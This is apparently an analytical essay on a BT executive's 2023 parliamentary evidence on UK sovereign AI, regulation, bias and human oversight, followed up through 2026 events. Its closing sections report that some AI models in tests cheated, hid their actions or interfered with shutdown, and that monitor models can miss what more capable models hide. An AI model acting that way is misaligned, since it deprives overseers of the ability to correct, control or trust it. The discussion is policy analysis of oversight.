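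Joseph spoke both for BT and as a member of the AI Council, and listeners could confuse the two roles. He said that "we have written to the Government" to ask for investment in language models, and UKTN's *UK risks losing out in AI ‘arms race’ says BT data chief* presented "we" as BT. But in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee transcript, he says he is speaking "as a member of the AI Council". The difference matters because BT might have gained from such an investment, while the Council was meant to be independent.

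Joseph described himself as "uncomfortably excited" about AI. He expected it to help with almost every job and to create new ones, but he was uncomfortable about inequality, skills and the UK falling behind. He didn't mention job losses. Three months later, BT said automation would account for some of its planned job cuts.

### The argument for a British language model

An MP asked each witness for one request to the government. Joseph's was to "allow British companies and sovereign capability to develop", meaning the ability to build and run AI without depending on foreign companies or states. He made the case for this in pieces over the morning. Put together, it goes like this:

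1. AI is an arms race, mainly between large American and Chinese companies.
2. Large language models are the part of AI that matters most.
3. A few of those companies hold the computing power and expertise needed to build them.
4. Without models of its own, the UK hands over control and is at risk in areas such as cybersecurity and healthcare.
5. The state should therefore invest in language models and bring companies, start-ups and universities together.

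The letter he mentioned was probably a version of the AI Council's draft memo *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (December 2022). It makes the same argument and warns about "handing the keys" of an important technology to overseas companies, but its recommendation is milder than Joseph's. The Council asked the government to examine the options for a national capability, set out the risks of doing nothing and draw up a plan, but it did not name a sum.

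The committee's chair introduced the phrase "arms race", and Joseph accepted it. He pointed out that big technology companies had been buying start-ups for 10 or 20 years, and that Baidu's shares had risen 15 per cent the day before on news that it would add language models to its search results. These examples are evidence of competition between companies, but not that countries are in the same race or that a country loses by coming third, where Joseph said the UK ranked.

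Two of his former colleagues on the Council later rejected the framing of AI as a race. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, and Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, gave evidence in April 2026 to another inquiry, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Lawrence argued that a race has one winner, so thinking of AI this way draws the UK towards the goals of big technology companies and away from its own problems in health, social care and education. He said he had helped planning officers in South Cambridgeshire build their own AI tools for about £20,000, then heard four months later that Google was going to solve planning across the country. Hall agreed, and blamed the press and the companies' marketing.

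Their objection is to the goal that a race implies, and most of Joseph's argument survives it. Hall had supported him at the 2023 hearing. Lawrence had led the group that wrote the AI Council's *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), which called for a national capability in language models and similar systems. (Joseph is not among the group's listed members.)

Joseph's focus on language models has held up well. In early 2023 people could still dismiss ChatGPT as a novelty, but by 2026 language models were the AI systems governments competed over. A national model may still be the wrong thing to build. Lawrence told MPs that over the next decade more would come from "orchestration", or getting AI agents to work together, than from individual models. People can do this without training a model.

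The British government has also backed a different approach, reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error instead of from human writing. *AI safety and sovereignty is the race to the swift*, a commentary by the law firm DWF, describes a British venture based on this approach that raised $1.1 billion from backers including the government's Sovereign AI programme and the chip maker Nvidia. The venture is probably Ineffable Intelligence, which a minister has named as one of the programme's investments.

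Neither Joseph nor the memo measured how concentrated computing power and expertise were. The Council's 2023 paper cited estimates that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had cost $5 million to $12 million to train. The UK could easily have paid that once, but keeping up as each new model costs more is harder. The memo noted that British start-ups lacked long-term capital and academics lacked computing power.

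Joseph seemed to contradict himself about expertise. He said early in the session that the UK "absolutely" had what it needed to build language models, but at the end he said that the big technology companies had the expertise. Both can be true, because some of the best British researchers work for foreign-owned companies such as Google's DeepMind. One of his examples of British strength was the half a billion that the German company BioNTech had put into a UK start-up, presumably InstaDeep, which BioNTech had agreed to buy outright the month before. Later in the session he complained that foreign companies had bought too many British start-ups.

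### The American cut-off of June 2026

The strongest support for Joseph's warning about control came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered the American AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that the British government spent a weekend lobbying for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". In a House of Lords debate, a peer said that Anthropic had had less than 90 minutes to comply (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The minister replied that the models were unavailable in the US as well, so the order was not aimed at the UK in particular.

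The US also stopped British officials from testing advanced American models. The White House had reversed that decision by October, according to press reports cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

Joseph foresaw the dependence, but he worried that large technology companies and "possibly China" would exploit it. Instead, an allied government cut off access, and the company had to obey.

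It is less clear that a British model would have helped. In June the UK lost access to the most capable models, and a national model would have replaced them only if it was nearly as good. A weaker one could keep basic services running, but so could a freely available model run on British computers. The Council argued in its memo that such models would lag behind the best ones, but a national model on a modest budget might lag too.

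Healthcare is a better case for sovereignty. Hall told the 2023 committee that language models trained on reliable NHS data could be very powerful, and asked whether the UK wanted to depend on foreign technology for that. This is a strong argument for controlling the data and the computers that run the model, which the UK could do without training a British model from scratch.

### BT and Project Glasswing

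The Council's memo forecast that within two to five years language models might be able to scan software for weaknesses and write code to exploit them. A little over three years later, in April 2026, Anthropic had a model that could do this, Claude Mythos Preview. It restricted the model to selected organisations, which would use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software under a scheme called Project Glasswing. Computer Weekly's *BT looks to strengthen network defences with Project Glasswing* lists only American founder members, including Apple, Google and Microsoft.

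Hall told MPs that month that AI companies "cry wolf all the time" about the dangers of their products. She was probably wrong in this case, because within weeks the project had identified more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to TechRadar's "AI is changing cyber security fast".

BT (2026) announced on 8 June that it had joined and was the first UK company to confirm its membership. In the speech announcing this, chief executive Allison Kirkby promised to support British AI so that the UK could be "an AI maker and not just a taker". This was close to what Joseph had told MPs, although BT was at that moment taking AI rather than making it.

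BT's decision supports Joseph's description of the problem. He had named cybersecurity as an area where the UK could be left behind, and three years later the company that runs much of the country's phone and broadband network went to an American supplier for help. But the decision doesn't show that a British alternative was feasible, or that depending on Anthropic had harmed BT. Access to Mythos Preview should have made BT's network safer.

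The American order came within days of BT's announcement. It named Mythos 5, a later model, and BT has not said whether it lost access to the preview version.

Joseph had made a similar choice himself when he was in charge of BT's data and the company moved it to Google's computers, so he knew why a company accepts this kind of dependence. In effect, he advised the government to pay for an alternative that BT had no commercial reason to build.

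### What the government did about sovereign AI

Joseph and his allies wanted different things from the government. He asked for "a national investment" and for ministers to use their power to bring people together. Hall thought bringing people together mattered more. She wanted the government to support a sovereign model, but "not in terms of money", because the money was already available. Sir Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist who appeared with her, wanted university researchers to have enough computing power to test language models as hard as companies do.

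The government's first steps were closest to Shadbolt's idea, though it gave the job to a body of its own. Minutes from the AI Council (2023) record initial funding of £100 million for the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute. Now called the AI Security Institute, it tests other organisations' models. The minister Viscount Camrose told a committee that the government saw the advantages "in principle" of building a model but would wait for evidence, according to a transcript published by UK Parliament.

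By June 2026 the government had committed £1.6 billion to what it called sovereign AI. Of this, £1.1 billion was for a hardware plan, including up to £400 million to buy new types of chips. The other £500 million was for a fund that buys stakes in British AI companies. According to the UK Sovereign AI Fund's *Backing British AI Startups*, a company can also get up to a million hours of computing time on the specialised chips that AI uses. A million hours would run about 114 chips for a year, whereas the leading developers train their models on many thousands.

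In November 2026 the fund invested in Fractile, a chip designer (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026). It also invested that month in Potential Sciences, which works on using AI to design medicines, and Agon, a defence company. On 2 December the government named the first two winners of another scheme for British AI companies (Cabinet Office, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, 2026).

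Ministers don't think sovereignty requires a British language model. The minister in the June debate defined it as "building leverage over key parts of the value chain", so that other countries need something the UK makes. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, argued in the same debate that the institute could lead a team to train a national model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". The minister promised to write to him about the proposal but did not commit to it.

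There are also good reasons to doubt the government's plan. IPPR's *Locked in*, a think tank paper from November 2026, concluded that the UK was unlikely to control a chokepoint in AI on its own, even with ambitious reforms. It recommended that the UK pool its strengths with other middle powers to manage its dependence on American models. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) reported that a Commons committee had asked ministers in July for an "over-arching plan" to reduce the country's dependence.

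The state now invests in British AI companies on a larger scale than in 2023, as Joseph wanted, but it has not committed to the national language model that he considered most important. Hall told MPs in 2026 that she could see no independent advice going into government now that the Council was gone.

### How he wanted the UK to regulate AI

Joseph supported the government's approach of having each industry's existing regulator oversee AI, such as the Financial Conduct Authority for banks. He called this the right model "for now". The approach suited BT, which already answered to the communications regulator, Ofcom, and would not have to deal with a new AI regulator as well.

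He also wanted rules that applied across industries. He proposed common principles on matters such as bias, a collection of example uses, and a risk framework that specified which risks were unacceptable. He thought regulators would need staff with new skills, and that the UK should stay close to work on international standards. Government officials were already discussing some of these ideas. According to the Council's minutes from April, officials asked members about a cross-sector risk framework.

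The witnesses disagreed about the European Union, which was then working on a single law for AI. Milward called it "a model of how not to do it". Joseph recommended looking at Singapore and at some elements of the EU's approach, which he would not rule out "in a blanket way". Like Joseph's own proposal, the EU's draft law sorted uses of AI by risk and banned those with unacceptable risks.

Regulation by industry works best when an AI system has one job. A bank's lending model, for example, is clearly the financial regulator's responsibility. But when a company sells the same language model to banks, hospitals and phone companies, no single industry regulator is responsible for it, and a flaw in the model may affect all three industries. Joseph's common principles would help only if somebody could enforce them against the developer.

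The Lords debate in 2026 exposed this gap. One peer said that the AI Security Institute had found ways around the safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have the legal power to delay or stop such launches. The minister replied that each sector's regulators were best placed to know the risks. The government was still taking the approach that Joseph had endorsed "for now" at the hearing more than three years earlier.

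### Privacy, bias and automation

Joseph told the committee that his three worries about AI were privacy, bias and "uncontrolled automation". He said least about privacy, but did say that organisations should ask whether they ought to do something with data as well as whether they can. He had dealt with this question in a data ethics group at the Home Office.

Joseph said bias could come from the data, the algorithms or the people who build them, and that all three were equally important. He thought the industry understood the first two fairly well, but that the third was harder. He argued that there would have been far fewer sexist and racist algorithms if the people building AI had been more diverse.

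This is plausible, because people are more likely to test for a problem that they or their families have experienced. But Joseph's only evidence was the make-up of his own team, which doesn't show whether BT's models were fairer. A diverse team can still train a model on skewed records. Gennai described more direct methods, such as checking whether a product works worse for some groups and adding data about people missing from the original data. These methods find bias regardless of who built the system, though somebody still has to decide which groups to check.

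Joseph proposed dealing with uncontrolled automation by keeping a "human in the loop", a person who checks or approves what the system does. He based this on the principle that a human with an algorithm always outperforms either one alone, which is not true in every case. In chess, strong players with computers once beat the best programs, but the programs have improved so much that human help now adds little. Research on joint decisions has also found that people with an AI adviser often do worse than the better of the two would alone, because they accept its mistakes or overrule it when it is right. A human check doesn't guarantee a better result, but it may still be worth having where someone must answer for the outcome.

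### AI that plans ahead or resists control

Two MPs raised a more extreme danger. Stephen Metcalfe suggested that an AI might see people as an obstacle to its task and remove them from the loop. Katherine Fletcher asked about "long-term planning algorithms" that might be smarter than people. In her example, an AI told to cure climate change gets rid of the world's cows through internet-connected feed suppliers before anyone notices. She asked whether anyone could turn such a system off.

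None of the witnesses thought their company was building a long-term planning algorithm, and Milward said he didn't know what one was. Gennai was less worried because people set an AI's objectives and monitor it. Joseph wasn't aware of BT working on any such models, and said that Fletcher's example might count as an unacceptable risk under the framework he had proposed. When Fletcher pressed him, he suggested a human in the loop, continuing checks, and "adversarial models" to test whether the system was producing the right outcomes. Fletcher asked whether a person could monitor what a system did without understanding how it worked. "I think so," Joseph said, adding that "the ultimate black box is our brain".

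That is a reasonable answer for a system that makes mistakes people can see. If an AI starts cancelling orders of cattle feed, someone who sees the orders can stop it. But putting a human in the loop doesn't answer Metcalfe's question, which was what happens if the AI removes that human. The comparison with the brain doesn't help much either. People can't fully explain their own decisions, but one person can't act in thousands of places at once, and others have long practice at judging when somebody is lying.

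Work on human oversight in 2025 and 2026 has made the MPs' question look more practical than it did at the hearing. AI agents now carry out long, multi-step tasks, often faster than a person can follow. In tests, some models have cheated, hidden what they were doing or interfered with attempts to shut them down. People who supervise a system that is usually right also tend to stop checking it carefully.

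Joseph's proposal for adversarial models has held up better than his proposal for a human in the loop. AI developers now use some models to monitor others, because no human team could review everything their agents do. This catches a good deal of bad behaviour, but a monitor can miss what a more capable model hides, and two models with similar training may share the same blind spots. Someone must also have the power to act on a warning. Joseph did not say who should have the authority to switch a system off, or how they could be sure it would stay off.
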